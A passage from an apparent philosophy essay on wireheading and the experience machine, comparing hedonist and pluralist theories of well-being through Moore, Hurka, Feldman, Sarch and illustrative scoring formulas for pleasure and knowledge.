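Moore then describes a case similar to the experience machine, seventy-one years before Nozick. A single person spends eternity contemplating scenery as beautiful, and keeping company with people as admirable, as anyone can imagine, but none of it exists. Moore judges a universe containing only this person to be far worse than one in which the scenery and the people are real. To test whether the second universe is better only because it contains more good things, he supposes that the scenery and the people do exist, but that the person only imagines them,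 without believing in them. This universe has all the value of their existence, yet Moore still finds it much worse than one in which the person knows they are there.

On Moore's view, knowing about the stars adds a great deal to the value of admiring them. But the wired scholar's pleasure comes from an electric current and has nothing to do with the stars, so the scholar's pleasure and knowledge don't form the sort of whole that Moore valued. He could therefore think that all this learning makes the scholar's life hardly any better than the life of a wirehead without it.

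### What is good about knowing

Hurka thinks knowledge has a value that doesn't depend on any emotion. In his view, it matches the mind to the world and exercises rational powers that other animals don't have. He thinks truth and justification each have some value separately, but are worth more together when the fact believed helps explain why the belief is justified. This resembles Moore's idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, with true belief and good evidence as the parts.

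Hurka's theory gives justification some value even without truth, so it rates the machine user's beliefs higher than one might expect. To illustrate, he supposes that a justified false belief is worth half as much as knowledge. In our figures, the machine user has only 1 of the 10 units of knowledge that her twin in reality has. If she has equally well-justified false beliefs in place of the other 9, they are worth 4.5, and her total is 5.5. The informed wirehead has 2 and the bare wirehead has 0, so on this view a deceived mind is much better than an empty one.

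Kauppinen asks why a rational connection to the world should be good for the person who has it, if lucky success would get them what they want just as well. He answers that we fare well when we flourish as the kind of beings we fundamentally are, and that we are, in part, creatures who ask why. Reasoning about the world aims at a connected explanation of how things are, so on his view it is good for us to reach one, at least about fairly fundamental matters.

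Kauppinen concludes that true belief, and even knowledge, does not benefit us in itself unless it forms part of such an understanding. We can learn that it is raining by stepping outside, without any reasoning. The informed wirehead's two truths would therefore probably be worth nothing to her. But Kauppinen thinks that grasping a subject is good for someone even if it happens by luck. He imagines a person who watches children playing soccer in a park and, through an unlikely chain of associations, gains a deep understanding of chess. If that understanding has some value, a wirehead's understanding might too, even if an engineer put it directly into her brain.

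A hedonist can ask why achieving reason's aim should benefit someone who doesn't care about it. Kauppinen replies that our desires may be alien to us, for instance if they result from indoctrination, whereas how we respond to reasons is part of who we are. That is a good answer when a cult or an electrode has made someone content with ignorance. But Kauppinen also counts the capacity for good and bad feeling as one of the capacities that define us. A hedonist could accept his general approach and say that this capacity is the only one that matters, in which case the wirehead is flourishing.

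Henry Sidgwick argued that we value knowledge for its benefits rather than as a good in itself. In *The Methods of Ethics* he observed that common sense is most impressed by knowledge when it has proved fruitful. He added that research that seems useless often turns out to be useful later. Even when it doesn't, it gives the researcher an innocent pleasure and encourages habits of mind likely to prove useful. As these benefits become fainter, people start to complain of wasted effort.

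Sidgwick's explanation fits many of our judgments, but more useful knowledge doesn't always seem more valuable. A train timetable is more useful to most of us than a theory of how the universe began, yet the theory seems the better thing to understand. Sidgwick could answer that millions of people enjoy reading about how the universe began. In *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, Hawkins (2015) gives a case that is harder for him to explain. She imagines developing dementia and forgetting her children without realizing it, so that she feels no regret. Her life still seems worse for it. A hedonist would have to say that we are thinking of the pleasure her memories would have given her, and that if an electrode supplied the same pleasure, forgetting her children would be no loss to her.

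### Blades of grass and grains of sand

Nozick once asked Hurka in a job interview whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. Hurka's lecture uses a similar example, the number of blades of grass on a lawn. If every truth counted equally, someone who spent the day counting the grass on one lawn after another might gain more than someone who spent it reading Newton, and the easiest way to make a wirehead knowledgeable would be to have her memorize a telephone directory.

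Pritchard argues in *Truth as a Fundamental Value* that truth can be a fundamental value without every truth, however trivial, being equally worth having. The difficulty is explaining what makes some truths worth more than others.

One proposal sets a threshold below which knowledge has no value. Hurka objects that any number of truths just below the threshold would then be worth less than a single truth just above it. He prefers to say that knowing the number of blades of grass has a tiny value. Trying to find out is almost always a mistake, because there is nearly always something better to do.

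Another difficulty is that anyone who knows one truth seems to know infinitely many. If you know that it is raining, you can also know that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on. Hurka suggests sorting truths into a large but finite number of kinds, so that each further truth of the same kind adds little or no value. A telephone directory, for example, would add very little after the first few names. The variety of someone's knowledge would then matter most.

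Hurka gives more weight to general truths. A truth can be general because it concerns many things at many times and places, as the laws of motion do. It can also be general because the person who knows it has used it to explain many other truths, and Hurka thinks this may matter more. To show how, he gives every known truth one unit of value, plus one for each other truth that it explains. Seven truths can then have three different totals:

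if none explains any other, 7 × 1 = 7;

if one explains the other six, 6 + (1 + 6) = 13;

if one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, 4 + 2 × (1 + 2) + (1 + 6) = 17.

In the last arrangement, the truth at the top explains the other six, two of them directly. The exact numbers don't matter to Hurka, but they show how knowing the same number of facts can be worth more than twice as much if the facts are connected. He recalls hiking past a pond near Toronto that biologists were studying. They would have known how the water temperature affected each species, so although their subject was only one pond, they would have understood it very well.

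Kauppinen accepts something like this kind of generality but not the other. He says knowing how salty the Atlantic is would be no better for him than knowing how salty a rock pool in West Cork is. He also disagrees with Hurka about whether a person must have used her knowledge to explain things. On Hurka's measure, a wired scholar who was too blissful to think anything through would get little credit for knowing the laws of physics, because she would never have used them to explain anything. On Kauppinen's view, she could benefit from her grasp of physics as long as she was able to use it.

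Both measures leave out a kind of importance that many people care about more. Joseph Moore reports in *Event Summary* (2024) that Hurka's test is purely formal, so knowing about good things is no better than knowing about bad things that explain just as much. A woman's knowledge that her husband loves her is not very general, and it may explain little outside their home. Yet few people would advise her to give it up to keep her knowledge of plate tectonics.

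Hawkins therefore concentrates on knowledge of the significant facts of one's own life, such as the main things one has done and why, what the important people in one's life are like and how they feel about one, and how one's projects have turned out. Nobody needs to know all of these facts. Hawkins can't say what she did on most days of any given year, and she doubts that suddenly remembering would make her much better off.

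Personal knowledge seems closer than general knowledge to what worries people about the experience machine. Kraut points out that in one version of the machine, a user could learn everything about physics, the life sciences and history. She might then do very well on Hurka's measure while being completely wrong about her marriage. But the value of personal knowledge is a poor basis for objecting to wireheading. An informed wirehead who had been stimulated since birth could know almost everything about her life, because hardly anything would have happened in it.

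### Better for the knower, or better for the world

Moore and Ross asked which universe is better. Hawkins notes that they did not treat what is good *for* a person as a distinct kind of value, which is the kind she and Kauppinen ask about.

The difference affects who loses by ignorance. If understanding is good for the person who has it, every bare wirehead is missing something. If the universe is better simply because somebody understands it, one scholar might be enough, and the other wireheads could enjoy themselves without making the world any worse. Someone who thought that each new knower improved the world, even if the knowledge did the knowers no good, would deny that one scholar is enough.

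Hedonists about well-being, and anyone else who accepts the experience requirement, can say that knowledge in itself makes the world better, but not that it makes the knower better off. Hedonists about value can't say either, because they think only pleasure is good in itself.

Even if knowledge benefits the knower, more of it may not always be better. *Commodious Knowledge*, a paper by Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, considers the value of having a good supply of knowledge rather than the value of single pieces of it, and proposes that a good life for us is one "rich enough in knowledge". If some amount of knowledge is enough, a person who already had that much might gain little from learning more.

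### What else the machine takes away

Many people take the experience machine to show that knowledge is good in itself. But Polly lacks real friends as well as knowledge, and nothing she does affects anyone. Hawkins argues that philosophers have overlooked an ambiguity in our reactions to such cases. When a deceived person's life seems bad to us, we may be responding to her ignorance, or to how different her life is from what she wants it to be.

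To separate the value of getting what you want from the value of knowing about it, suppose a father wants his children to do well but doesn't care whether he ever finds out. On a desire theory, he benefits if they do well, whether or not he knows. If only knowledge mattered, he would be better off knowing that they had failed than not knowing that they had succeeded. Both verdicts are hard to believe. Hawkins finds it odd to say that her own children's success would benefit her if they lived far away and she could never learn of it.

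Hawkins considers a compromise in which events can benefit or harm us only if we know about them. Climbing Everest is then good for a climber because she really climbed it, but only if she knows she did. Awkwardly, this implies that an affair does not harm a husband who never hears of it, so his friends have a reason to keep quiet. If knowledge is also good in itself, telling him harms him in one way and benefits him in another, which Hawkins thinks is about right. She hasn't made up her mind about the compromise, but on this view someone could reject the machine while thinking that knowledge matters mainly because we need it to benefit from other goods.

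We can also change the machine so that it takes away fewer things. Suppose Polly finds out that she is in a machine and that her husband is part of the program, but still enjoys it all as much as before. She is now much like someone absorbed in a novel. Moore would count this as an improvement, since he ranked imagination above false belief. But she still has no husband and does nothing that affects anyone. If her life still seems much worse than Molly's, ignorance can't be the reason.

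Kraut uses the comparison with novels to defend the machine. People who love literature spend much of their time alone, among characters who don't exist and whose fates they can't change, and Kraut thinks it would be philistine to say that such a life has little value. This is a good defence of Polly's life once she knows where she is, but it is less convincing before that, because people who read novels don't believe they have real relationships with the characters.

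Now suppose that several real people share one machine, as in Crisp's version, but none of them realizes it. They are wrong about almost everything physical, including their houses, the mountains and even where their own bodies are, but they are right about which of them are kind, what they have said to one another and who loves whom. Their actions also really affect one another. Their lives seem much closer to ordinary life than Polly's does, which suggests that real company matters more than an accurate view of one's surroundings.

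These people still know one another, so their case doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant. If one of them came to believe, wrongly, that all the others were simulations, she would still have friends who care about her, but she would no longer know it. If she has lost something even before her mood or behaviour changes, then knowing about her friends was worth something in addition to having them. This is hard to test, because someone who thinks her friends are only programs can hardly go on being a friend to them. Friendship may be one of Moore's wholes, with knowledge as a part that we can't remove without spoiling the rest.

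In the reverse case, a spectator watches the whole world from behind glass. She understands everything she sees but has no effect on it, and she has never had a friend. She enjoys watching as much as Polly enjoys the machine. If the machine were bad only because its users lack knowledge, the spectator's life should be better than Molly's, because it is just as pleasant and she knows far more. That is hard to believe, so the machine must deprive its users of more than knowledge.

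Kraut might still say that the spectator has a good life, since contemplation can be rich and absorbing. But he would say the same if everything behind the glass were fiction, provided the experience was just as rich. To support the value of accuracy, we have to compare her with a second spectator who has the same experiences and pleasure but is watching a film that she mistakes for the real world. The first spectator may well seem better off. Because neither life includes action or relationships, this is better evidence for the value of knowledge than the original machine provides, though the freebie problem remains.

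The comparison could also make knowledge seem less valuable than it is. Suppose, as Moore might, that knowledge and friendship are worth nothing apart and 10 units together. Taking either away from someone who has both would remove 10 units of value, but giving a friendless spectator any amount of knowledge would add none. A small difference between the two spectators would therefore be weak evidence of what knowledge is worth to someone who has friends.

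## Pleasure that counts for more when its object is real or worthy

Moore thought that enjoying a landscape is much better when the landscape exists and we know that it does. A hedonist can accept something close to this without counting knowledge as a second good. Pleasure remains the only good, but a given amount of it counts for more when its object is real or worthy of pleasure. On this view, someone who enjoys watching the real world is better off than someone who enjoys an equally absorbing film and mistakes it for the world, even though their experiences feel the same.

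Theories of this kind multiply. Whenever someone is pleased about something,

value = amount of pleasure × a factor set by what the pleasure is about.

Ordinary hedonism uses a factor of 1 for everything, so a torturer's pleasure counts as much as an equal pleasure in a friend's recovery.

### Pleasure in what is true

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman builds several forms of hedonism on attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased that something is so. The basic form does not adjust a pleasure's value for whether its object is real or worthy. Sarch (2009) explains in *On the Objectivity of Welfare* that this form measures the amount of pleasure as its intensity times its duration, and counts only pleasure taken in something for its own sake. The person must believe that the thing is so, but the belief may be false, as when a man is delighted that his wife loves him but she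 doesn't.

Feldman's truth-adjusted version gives such a pleasure less value. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, writes the rule for a pleasure of intensity *I* as

value = *I*, if what the person is pleased about is real;

value = *I* × *n*, if it is not, where *n* is well below 1.

Berkovski imagines a tennis fan who is thrilled to shake Roger Federer's hand and learns a year later that the man was a lookalike. The discovery can't change how thrilling the handshake was. On the truth-adjusted theory, the fan enjoyed the moment as much as he thought, but it added less to his life than he thought.

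Suppose *n* is one tenth. If all the pleasures of the experience-machine life rest on falsehoods, its value falls from 30 to 3, below the ordinary life's 10. The same life lived in reality is still worth 30. Nozick's supporters wanted this result, and the hedonist has reached it without giving up the claim that only pleasure is good.

Not everything that pleases the machine's user is false, however. Berkovski describes someone who enjoys what seems to be a cheesecake but is really chicken. If he is pleased to be eating cheesecake, he is mistaken. If he is pleased to be having this taste, he can't be, because he is having it. Polly's pleasure in her marriage is of the first kind, but much of her pleasure in food, music and warm baths may be of the second. If a share *s* of her pleasure is in the experiences themselves, her life is worth

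30 × *s* + 3 × (1 − *s*) = 3 + 27*s*.

That exceeds 10 once *s* is more than about 26 per cent. Even if pleasure in falsehoods counted for nothing, the machine would still be the better option once more than a third of her pleasure was in the experiences themselves.

Like the man who enjoys the taste, the informed wirehead takes pleasure in a feeling she really has, so she keeps all 100 units. Feldman's account of sensory pleasure, restated in *Reply to Elinor Mason and Alastair Norcross* (2007), supports this reading because it makes the person's own feeling the object of the pleasure, whatever caused it. Even a wirehead who wrongly thought that his bliss came from a wife's love would lose only the part of his pleasure that was about the wife.

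The wired scholar also keeps 100, for the same reason. The scholar's learning makes no difference, because the pleasure isn't about any of it.

The bare wirehead, who has no beliefs about the world, is harder to score. They may still believe that they are feeling this sensation, in which case the belief is true and the score is 100. If they lack even that belief, Feldman's account implies that they aren't pleased about anything and so have no sensory pleasure either. The score is then 0, but only because there is no pleasure to multiply, and an engineer could raise it to 100 by supplying the one belief. If electrical bliss isn't about anything, like the cheerful moods in an objection that Buscicchi and van der Deijl (2023) analyse, the rule doesn't specify which factor to use.

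### Pleasure in what deserves it

To discount the wirehead's pleasure, a hedonist needs a reason other than falsehood. Feldman developed one in response to the example of Porky, who spends his life having sex with pigs and has no illusions about them. On the desert-adjusted version of Feldman's theory, a pleasure is worth more if its object deserves it, as something good or beautiful does, and less if its object is evil or ugly.

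Feldman adjusts pain too, so that a pain is less bad if its object deserves to be a source of pain. Sarch thinks this is a mistake. He compares someone in agony because soldiers have murdered their family with someone in equal agony because scientists have cured cancer. Grief is the fitting response to a murder, so the rule implies that the first person is better off. Sarch therefore doesn't count any pain as less bad because of its object.

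Many people would say that a wirehead's bliss doesn't deserve a lifetime of delight, even though it isn't obviously evil or ugly. Robert Adams, who holds that we benefit from enjoying what is excellent, observes that few parents would want a lifetime of narcotic highs for their children, however much the children enjoyed it. Suppose that pleasure in an unworthy object counts one twentieth as much as pleasure in a worthy one. The table shows the effect of each factor alone and of both together. It is based on the assumption that the ordinary life's pleasures are about real and worthy things, that the machine user's are about worthy things that don't exist, and that all three wireheads are pleased only about their own feelings.

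| Case | Pleasure per year | Adjusted for truth | Adjusted for worth | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Experience-machine life | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| The same life lived in reality | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Any of the three wireheads | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Counting pleasure for more when its object is real gives a hedonist a reason to rank ordinary life above a life of illusion in the machine, but not above wireheading. Ranking it above wireheading requires counting pleasure for more when its object is worthy. That adjustment doesn't solve the problem of illusion, because a loving marriage is a worthy thing to be pleased about even when the machine has made it up. So a hedonist who wants to rank ordinary life above both needs both adjustments.

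That judgement holds only while the wirehead's pleasure is moderate. If a stronger current gave a wirehead 10,000 units a year, one twentieth of that would still be 500, which is more than the ordinary life's 10. With a factor *f*, the wirehead's life ranks lower only if it contains less than 10 ÷ *f* units of pleasure a year, which is 200 in this case. A smaller factor raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. For the wirehead's life always to rank lower, the theory must count unworthy pleasure as worth nothing, or there must be a limit to how much pleasure one mind can have.

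A limit on each mind doesn't help a hedonist about value, because the resources for one ordinary life can sustain 100 wireheads, whose 5 units each also add up to 500. A factor below one thousandth would reverse that result, but wireheads that need fewer resources would reverse it again, so only a factor of zero would always rule out favoring hedonium.

### The price of zero

Some philosophers do set the factor at zero. Shelly Kagan, who devised the case of the deceived businessman, is one of several who have arrived at the idea that well-being consists in enjoying the good. Kagan notes, according to Fanciullo's *Reviving Hedonism* (2020), that we can read this in three ways. The pleasure may benefit us, provided its object is good; the good thing may benefit us, provided we enjoy it; or both may benefit us, each provided the other is present. Only the first is a form of hedonism, but on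 all three a wirehead who enjoys nothing good gets no benefit.

The wired scholar is no better off on this theory. She has a great deal of knowledge and pleasure, but neither benefits her because she doesn't enjoy the knowledge. This would change if the stimulation made her ecstatic about each theorem she understood. She would then have 100 units of pleasure in something both real and worthy, and she would fit the ideal of enjoying the good better than most of us do, even though her pleasure still came from direct stimulation. The theory therefore counts against wireheading only because of what wireheads usually enjoy.

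Fanciullo thinks a factor of zero is too harsh, because it implies that a life whose only pleasures are in things of no objective worth is no better for the person than never having lived. Sarch has a similar worry about Derek Parfit's suggestion that pleasure in many kinds of object has no value, since drinking beer and driving a Ferrari with the top down seem to do people some good. Fanciullo thinks that even a torturer's pleasure, if it were intense enough and lasted for ever, would be better for the torturer than non-existence, and infers that every pleasure benefits us at least a little. On Fanciullo's own "objective hedonism", a worthy object can therefore increase a pleasure's value, but an unworthy one never reduces it to zero. This is more plausible in the case of beer, but it also means that a wirehead's pleasure could outweigh pleasure in worthy things if the current were strong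 enough.

It is also hard to discount the wirehead's pleasure without discounting everyone's. Feldman's man on the beach enjoys the warmth on his skin, which is a feeling, like the wirehead's bliss. Suppose pleasure in mere feelings always counts at one twentieth, and 6 of the ordinary life's 10 units come from such pleasure. The ordinary life is then worth 4 + 6 ÷ 20 = 4.3, which is again less than the wirehead's 5.

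Sarch offers a way to treat the two differently. He was answering Michael DePaul's example of Jim Bob, who wins a high-school baseball championship with a home run and spends the rest of his life delighted about it. Betty Ann has a hundred successes, each as worthy as his home run, and enjoys each for a hundredth of the time. Their total pleasure is equal, but her life seems better. Sarch proposes that we ask how fitting it is for this person to take this much pleasure in this thing for this long. An afternoon's delight in the sun would pass that test, and fifty years of delight in a current probably wouldn't. But the test counts the length and strength of the bliss against it, while a hedonist would normally count them in its favor.

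### Whether this is still hedonism

Berkovski makes the same objection to Feldman that critics made to Mill: something besides pleasure must be making the life better. Suppose all of Polly's pleasures rest on falsehoods. Molly and Polly are equally pleased throughout their lives, yet the truth-adjusted theory gives Molly 30 units a year and Polly 3. The 27-unit difference can't come from how pleased they are, so being right must contribute something.

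One of Feldman's two replies is that the object of an attitudinal pleasure is part of the pleasure. If so, delight in a sonata and delight in a pigsty are different pleasures, and we can value them differently without looking at anything beyond the pleasures themselves. He admits that this takes "a certain amount of conceptual leeway". Berkovski answers that we could equally well decide to use the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it, and nothing about desks would follow. The reply also works better for worth than for truth. Molly and Polly are both pleased that a kind husband loves them, but only Molly's husband exists. For that to make their pleasures different, Molly's husband would have to be part of her pleasure, which is a strange idea of pleasure.

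The other reply relies on defining a theory as hedonistic if, in the wording Heyns quotes, its basic bearers of value are all "pure attributions of some sort of pleasure or pain". Feldman's adjusted theories are meant to meet this definition, because they hold that a truth or a symphony that pleases nobody is worth nothing. This is a real difference from pluralism, but Berkovski thinks it is smaller than it looks, since Aristotle, who attacked hedonism, also held that pleasure is good when it belongs to a good activity and bad when it belongs to a bad one.

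Whether we call the adjusted theory hedonism matters less than which arguments can still support it. Much of hedonism's support came from the experience requirement and the thought that pleasures are good because of how they feel. Someone who ranks Molly above Polly can't appeal to either. Adjusted hedonism fits our reactions to the cases better than the original did, but it gives up the best reasons for believing the original.

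Wayne Sumner places conditions on the person rather than on the pleasure. He holds that happiness makes a life go well only if the person is informed and autonomous. Berkovski takes being informed to mean having no false belief that supports one's view that one's life is going well. A man who thinks his life is going well, but would not if he learned of his wife's affair, is not informed. Being autonomous means having examined one's values critically, so a contented slave who has never questioned slavery is not autonomous.

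These conditions exclude only some wireheads. Someone wired from birth is excluded because she has never examined anything. A philosopher who thought about it for ten years, understood exactly what the current would do and then plugged in seems to meet both conditions, at least for as long as she can still reflect on her choice. Sumner's theory, unlike the desert-adjusted theory, therefore does not discount the pleasure of a well-informed volunteer.

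Berkovski argues that this theory isn't hedonism either, because two people with the same pleasures can differ in well-being if only one of them is informed. The theory also doesn't settle how well off the uninformed person is. If we ignore his pleasures, we go from counting only pleasure to not counting it at all, and if we discount them, we return to Feldman's view. Berkovski also objects that nothing explains why happiness, information and autonomy belong together, so the conditions seem to have been added to handle awkward examples. That objection is fair, though pluralists who list several goods have to answer it too.

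### Saying what is worthy

The case against wireheading now rests on worth, so it depends on what makes an object worthy of pleasure. Feldman gives examples but no general account, and Sarch considers several. One option, that a thing deserves pleasure to the extent that it is good, is circular for utilitarians. They measure how good things are by people's well-being, and the theory would then measure well-being by how good things are.

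Adams holds that a thing is excellent to the extent that it resembles God. Sarch objects that some ways of resembling God don't make a thing better for us to enjoy. God is eternal and has no body, for example, but a meal wouldn't be better for us to enjoy if it never ended.

Another way to specify which objects are worthy is to list them. Sarch borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena that includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Pluralists believe these same things are good, so a hedonist who adopts the list still relies on the pluralists' goods, using them to multiply the value of pleasure. A list also doesn't explain why its items belong on it.

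Sarch prefers to appeal to the approval of an ideal observer, someone who is fully rational, well informed and free of bias. He expects such an observer to approve of pleasure in the things on Frankena's list. But presumably the observer would approve of delight in friendship for a reason. If the reason is that friendship is good, the account still depends on Frankena's list. If the observer needs no reason, it isn't clear why the observer couldn't also approve of the wirehead's delight, as Tännsjö or Crisp might.

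Feldman also replies that hedonists may not need the adjustments at all. He suspects that people who give less weight to Porky's pleasures are projecting their own tastes onto him. According to Fanciullo, by 2010 Feldman had rejected the adjusted view and held that well-being depends only on how intense our pleasures are and how long they last. This view avoids every difficulty about worth, and it puts the wirehead's well-being back at 100.

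### When there is nothing to multiply

Lin's comparison of two lives that feel identical, one of them in a machine, doesn't count against the truth-adjusted theory, which already ranks the real life higher. Pluralists need a case in which some other good makes a difference that no factor can capture. In Sarch's first attempt, Jack and Jill get equal pleasure from looking at the same paintings. Jill painted them, and although she takes no pleasure in that fact, her life seems somewhat better than Jack's. But a hedonist can say that it is more fitting for Jill to enjoy the paintings, and give her pleasure a slightly higher factor. As long as a life contains some pleasure, it seems that a suitable factor can account for the effect of almost any other good.

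Theories that multiply the value of pleasure by the worth of its object can't assign value to a life without pleasure, because zero times any factor is zero. Sarch therefore imagines a person who, by a genetic fluke, can't feel pleasure or pain. With no fear and no distractions, this person pursues worthwhile goals and succeeds brilliantly. These theories imply that such a life is worth nothing to the person who lives it. Sarch can't accept this and concludes that success must be a second good.

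Fanciullo has the opposite reaction to a similar case, in which someone knows that 6 + 10 = 16 and is completely indifferent to knowing it. Fanciullo doubts that this knowledge makes the person any better off, or that a whole life of such knowledge would if it contained no pleasure. The two reactions are compatible, because Sarch's achiever is pursuing goals, while Fanciullo's knower doesn't care about anything they know. A simple sum is also a very dull piece of knowledge, so a fairer test would be someone who understood how stars form and felt nothing about it.

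## Whether a separate value for knowledge blocks wireheading

A theory that values knowledge separately from pleasure can give some value to understanding how stars form, even in someone who feels nothing about it. In *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Heathwood calls this a "more ecumenical" alternative to the two views that open Plato's *Philebus*, that pleasure is the good and that knowledge is the good.

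Pluralists who value both pleasure and knowledge still have to say how the two combine, and what their view implies about wireheads depends on how they do. Philosophers have described several ways, mostly without numbers. The formulas, weights and scores below are illustrations based on the invented figures for the six cases. They show how a rule ranks the cases and what would reverse the ranking.

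### Adding the two goods

The simplest pluralism treats the goods as independent and adds them, as Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, explains. With pleasure *P* and knowledge *K*,

value = *P* + *kK*,

where *k* is how many units of pleasure one unit of knowledge is worth. The ordinary life scores 10 + 10*k* and the machine life 30 + *k*, so the ordinary life is better when 9*k* is more than 20. The same method gives the weight needed against each rival.

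| Rival to the ordinary life | The ordinary life is better if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Experience-machine life | about 2.2 |
| Bare wirehead | 9 |
| Informed wirehead | 11.25 |
| Informed wirehead with 10,000 units of pleasure | about 1,249 |
| Wired scholar | no weight is enough |

A pluralist who gives knowledge a weight of 5 would refuse Nozick's machine but accept the electrode, so refusing the machine doesn't commit anyone to refusing wireheading. The informed wirehead's life has a higher total value than the bare wirehead's because the theory also counts her two units of knowledge.

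A weight of 12 is enough to rank the ordinary life above both wireheads, but it has strange results elsewhere. Someone with 11 units of knowledge and no pleasure all year would score 132, against 130 for the ordinary life. A tenth more knowledge would therefore outweigh all the ordinary person's pleasure that year. As Hurka points out, such ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of units, so the number 12 doesn't by itself mean that knowledge is twelve times as valuable as pleasure. The comparison between the two lives, however, would be the same in any units.

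Even this weight is enough only if the wirehead's pleasure is moderate. Against an informed wirehead with *P* units of pleasure, *k* has to exceed (*P* − 10) ÷ 8. Whatever weight a pluralist chooses, enough pleasure will therefore put the wirehead ahead. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, raises the same doubt about simple pluralism, asking whether a life of mindless pleasures could still be ideal if the pleasures were intense enough.

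Raising the weight on knowledge also makes it easier for knowledge to compensate for suffering. Lin (2024), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, describes the problem for pluralists: intuitively, a life with no pleasure and two years of unrelenting agony can only go so well, but a second basic good seems able to make it as good as we like. With a weight of 12, a year with −1,000 units of pleasure and 100 units of knowledge scores +200.

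### Limiting what pleasure can contribute

A pluralist could instead say that each further unit of pleasure improves a life less than the one before, and that there is a limit to what pleasure can contribute. For example,

value = 20*P* ÷ (*P* + 10) + *kK*.

The pleasure part is 10 for the ordinary life, 15 for the machine life and about 18.2 for a wirehead with 100 units. It stays below 20 however strong the current, so the informed wirehead scores less than 20 + 2*k*, while the ordinary life scores 10 + 10*k*. If *k* is above 1.25, no amount of pleasure can raise her score above that of the ordinary life.

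This formula fits some of what Hurka says about pleasure, though it isn't his. In a review of Hurka's book *The Best Things in Life*, Kraut quotes his judgment that a world containing nothing but intense, mindless pleasures, such as eating chocolate, would be "only somewhat good". But Hurka could also reach that judgment by giving pleasure a low but constant value, and then a strong enough current would still produce enough pleasure to outweigh the value of knowledge.

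In *Lopsided Lives*, Theron Pummer examines limits of this kind on the other goods, which pluralists could use to deny that knowledge or friendship can make up for pain, however great. In one illustration, raising those goods from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to a life's score, but raising them from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it implausible that a huge difference should hardly matter when a much smaller one matters a great deal. In our formula, likewise, raising pleasure from 10 units to 30 adds 5 points, but raising it from a thousand to a million adds about 0.2.

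A hedonist will object that the person with a million units of pleasure feels incomparably better. This is a serious objection, though no one has yet felt that much pleasure and so no one can judge it from experience. A similar limit on the disvalue of pain would be much harder to accept, since it would imply that making an agony a thousand times more intense hardly matters. Pluralists can avoid this implication by limiting only the value of pleasure. Hurka already thinks that pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good.

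### Balancing the goods against each other

Hurka's 2019 paper describes another structure, in which each good matters more when a life has less of it than of the other. Someone who has had far more pleasure than knowledge then gains more from a little knowledge than from a large increase in pleasure. Hurka gives no formula. One that behaves in this way is

value = 2*PK* ÷ (*P* + *K*).

The ordinary life scores 10 and the informed wirehead about 3.9. Doubling her pleasure to 200 units would add only 0.04, whereas one more unit of knowledge would add 1.9. Even unlimited pleasure would only bring her score close to 4, still below the ordinary life's 10.

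Simply multiplying *P* by *K* would not have this result. The bare wirehead would score 0, but the informed wirehead would score 200 and the ordinary life only 100. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses multiplication to model how a future that is excellent in most respects could lose nearly all its value through one flaw.

The balancing formula also gives the bare wirehead 0, however much pleasure she feels. Hurka's version is less strict, since he allows that a life with immense pleasure and nothing else might still be ideal. A score of 0 conflicts with Lin's (2014) claim in *Pluralism About Well-Being* that whenever someone feels a pleasure, they gain something good at exactly that time. Lin takes this claim as a starting point for any theory. We could accommodate it by adding a little value for pleasure as such, but unless that value had a limit, a strong enough current would again make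 wireheading the better choice.

### Making knowledge a condition

A stricter rule counts pleasure only in someone who knows enough. Suppose that

value = *K* + *P*, if *K* is at least 5;

value = *K*, if it is less.

The ordinary life scores 20, the informed wirehead 2 and the bare wirehead 0. Stronger currents make no difference to either wirehead.

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* raises a problem for conditions of this kind. If only the pleasures of beings with beliefs and desires matter, the pleasures of some animals might not. Requiring knowledge would likewise exclude the pleasures of mice and newborn babies.

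It would also produce what Pummer calls "hypersensitivity", where an arbitrarily large difference in well-being depends entirely on a very slight difference in the facts. Someone with 100 units of pleasure and exactly 5 of knowledge scores 105, but if she forgets a few facts and her knowledge drops to 4.99, her total score falls to 4.99. If she had 10,000 units of pleasure, the same lapse would lower her score by about 10,000.

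Pummer doubts that making the boundary vague, so that nobody crosses it at a particular moment, would remove the sudden drop on the usual accounts of vagueness. Some philosophers think a vague boundary is precise but unknowable. On that view, the drop is still there. Others think there is definitely a boundary, although no particular point is definitely the boundary, so there is still a sudden drop somewhere.

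Counting pleasure gradually as knowledge increases removes the drop, but some wireheads again score higher than the ordinary life, which scores 20. If the share of pleasure that counts rises steadily from nothing at *K* = 0 to all of it at *K* = 5, two-fifths of the informed wirehead's pleasure counts and she scores 42. If the share starts to rise only at *K* = 4 and still reaches all of it at *K* = 5, none of her pleasure counts, but a wirehead with 4.2 units of knowledge scores 24.2.

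### Putting knowledge first

If knowledge has lexical priority over pleasure, we compare lives by knowledge first and by pleasure only if they tie. The informed wirehead, with 2 units of knowledge, then ranks above the machine user, with 1, and the bare wirehead comes last. All three rank below the ordinary life, however much pleasure they have.

Hurka objects to such rankings using the example of virtue. If virtue had infinite value compared with pleasure, a virtuous person in unremitting agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and becoming ecstatic but slightly less virtuous would make that life worse. Applied to knowledge, such a ranking implies that a life with 10.01 units of knowledge and −1,000 of pleasure is better than one with 10 units of knowledge and 30 of pleasure, but it is hard to believe that a few extra facts could be worth so much suffering.

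W. D. Ross tried a similar ranking for virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first placed virtue higher on a single scale than pleasure could ever reach, and later decided that the two don't share a scale because they are valuable in different ways. This explains why no amount of pleasure could outweigh virtue, but it doesn't make the corresponding verdict about knowledge and agony easier to accept.

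The table compares the rules, using *k* = 12 in the addition column and *k* = 1.5 in the limited-pleasure column. Scores cannot be compared across columns.

| Case | Addition | Limited pleasure | Balancing | Minimum knowledge | Rank by knowledge, then pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
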